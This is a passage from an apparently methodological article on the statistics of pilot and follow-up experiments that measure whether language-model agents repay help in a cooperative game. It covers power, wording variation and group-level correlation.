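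Critics of these measures include Gelman, one of their inventors. In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) recommends the calculations to others but would not typically use them directly, because they still depend on statistical significance, which Gelman considers a bad way to summarise data. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this hard to reconcile with the original article's firm recommendation. This disagreement about which tool researchers should use doesn't affect the arithmetic of the pilot, where anyone who reports only significant results will report at least 50 points.

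### What a pilot is good for

Ten episodes are enough to find out whether the experiment works. The researcher can check that the partner's help reaches the agent, that the agent understands how to send a point, and that the record shows who did what. Reading all forty transcripts will reveal misunderstandings, such as an agent that thinks sending a point reduces its partner's score. The pilot also shows what an episode costs and roughly how often replies are unreadable.

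A small pilot can also rule out extreme claims. For example, 1 repayment in 10 opportunities is strong evidence, for that model and prompt, against the claim that agents nearly always repay their helpers. A pilot can also suggest ideas to test, such as whether agents stop repaying when the game is about to end. Ye and colleagues set the lowest standard of evidence for such exploratory work, but still ask researchers to check that the pattern doesn't come from a single prompt, random seed or model. They ask for more evidence to support claims about the mechanism, and the most for using a simulation to guide policy.

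A pilot is usually too small to estimate the within-run correlation precisely enough for planning a larger study. Qiu cites Eldridge and colleagues, who found this in simulations of medical trials. A planner should assume a fairly high correlation instead.

### A design for the follow-up study

The follow-up should be able to separate three things that the pilot mixed together: general generosity, repayment without being asked, and repayment on request. Four conditions do this:

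| | Partner has helped the agent | Partner has not helped |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt** | Unasked repayment plus general giving | General giving |
| **Norm of repayment** | Prompted repayment plus general giving | Giving caused by the norm alone |

Subtracting the right-hand column from the left gives the part of an agent's giving that responds to help. A program should play the partner, so that the partner helps in exactly the episodes the design specifies. The plain prompt should include a neutral sentence of the same length as the norm. In each episode, the agent should make one recorded decision about whether to send a point, and this decision is the main measure. Thanks, amounts and later transfers are secondary measures, and the researcher should label them as secondary before collecting any data.

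To account for the effect of wording, the researcher can write the instructions in twelve ways and use each version in all four conditions. Comparing the conditions within each wording cancels out differences in how generous each wording makes the agents, just as Miller recommends comparing two models on the same questions. Running eight episodes for each wording in each condition gives 96 episodes per condition, or 384 for one model.

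This is more than the 60 in the earlier calculation because the norm may work better in some wordings than in others. If its effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average effect is

√(0.10²/12 + 0.30/96) = 0.063,

or 6.3 points. The 0.30 is the sum of the two variances at rates of 10% and 30%. A real rise of 20 points is then a little over three standard errors, and a test on the twelve within-wording differences has about 80% power. These figures are for the effect of the norm on agents that received help. Asking whether the norm has a different effect on agents that received none, or whether it works better on one model than on another, means comparing two differences. That doubles the variance and takes about twice as many episodes per condition.

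The researcher should use a fixed model version wherever the provider offers one, record the date of each call and run all conditions in random order. An unreadable reply should be retried once and, if the retry is also unreadable, put in a separate category. The researcher should report the results with and without that category. The number of episodes should stay at 384 whatever the early results are, unless the plan includes interim tests with stricter thresholds.

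If the question is about groups of language models rather than single agents, the run becomes the unit of analysis. Suppose ten agents each make one decision per run. Matching the information in 96 independent decisions would take 19 runs per condition if the within-run correlation is 0.1, and 36 if it is 0.3. Since nobody knows the correlation for credit, 36 runs is the safer plan, and the results would provide an estimate of it.

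A count of zero would also be informative in a study of this size. If none of the 96 agents under the plain prompt paid its helper, the upper end of the Wilson interval would be about 4%, compared with 28% for a count of zero in ten episodes. The researcher could then say that the model rarely repays help without being asked in that game.
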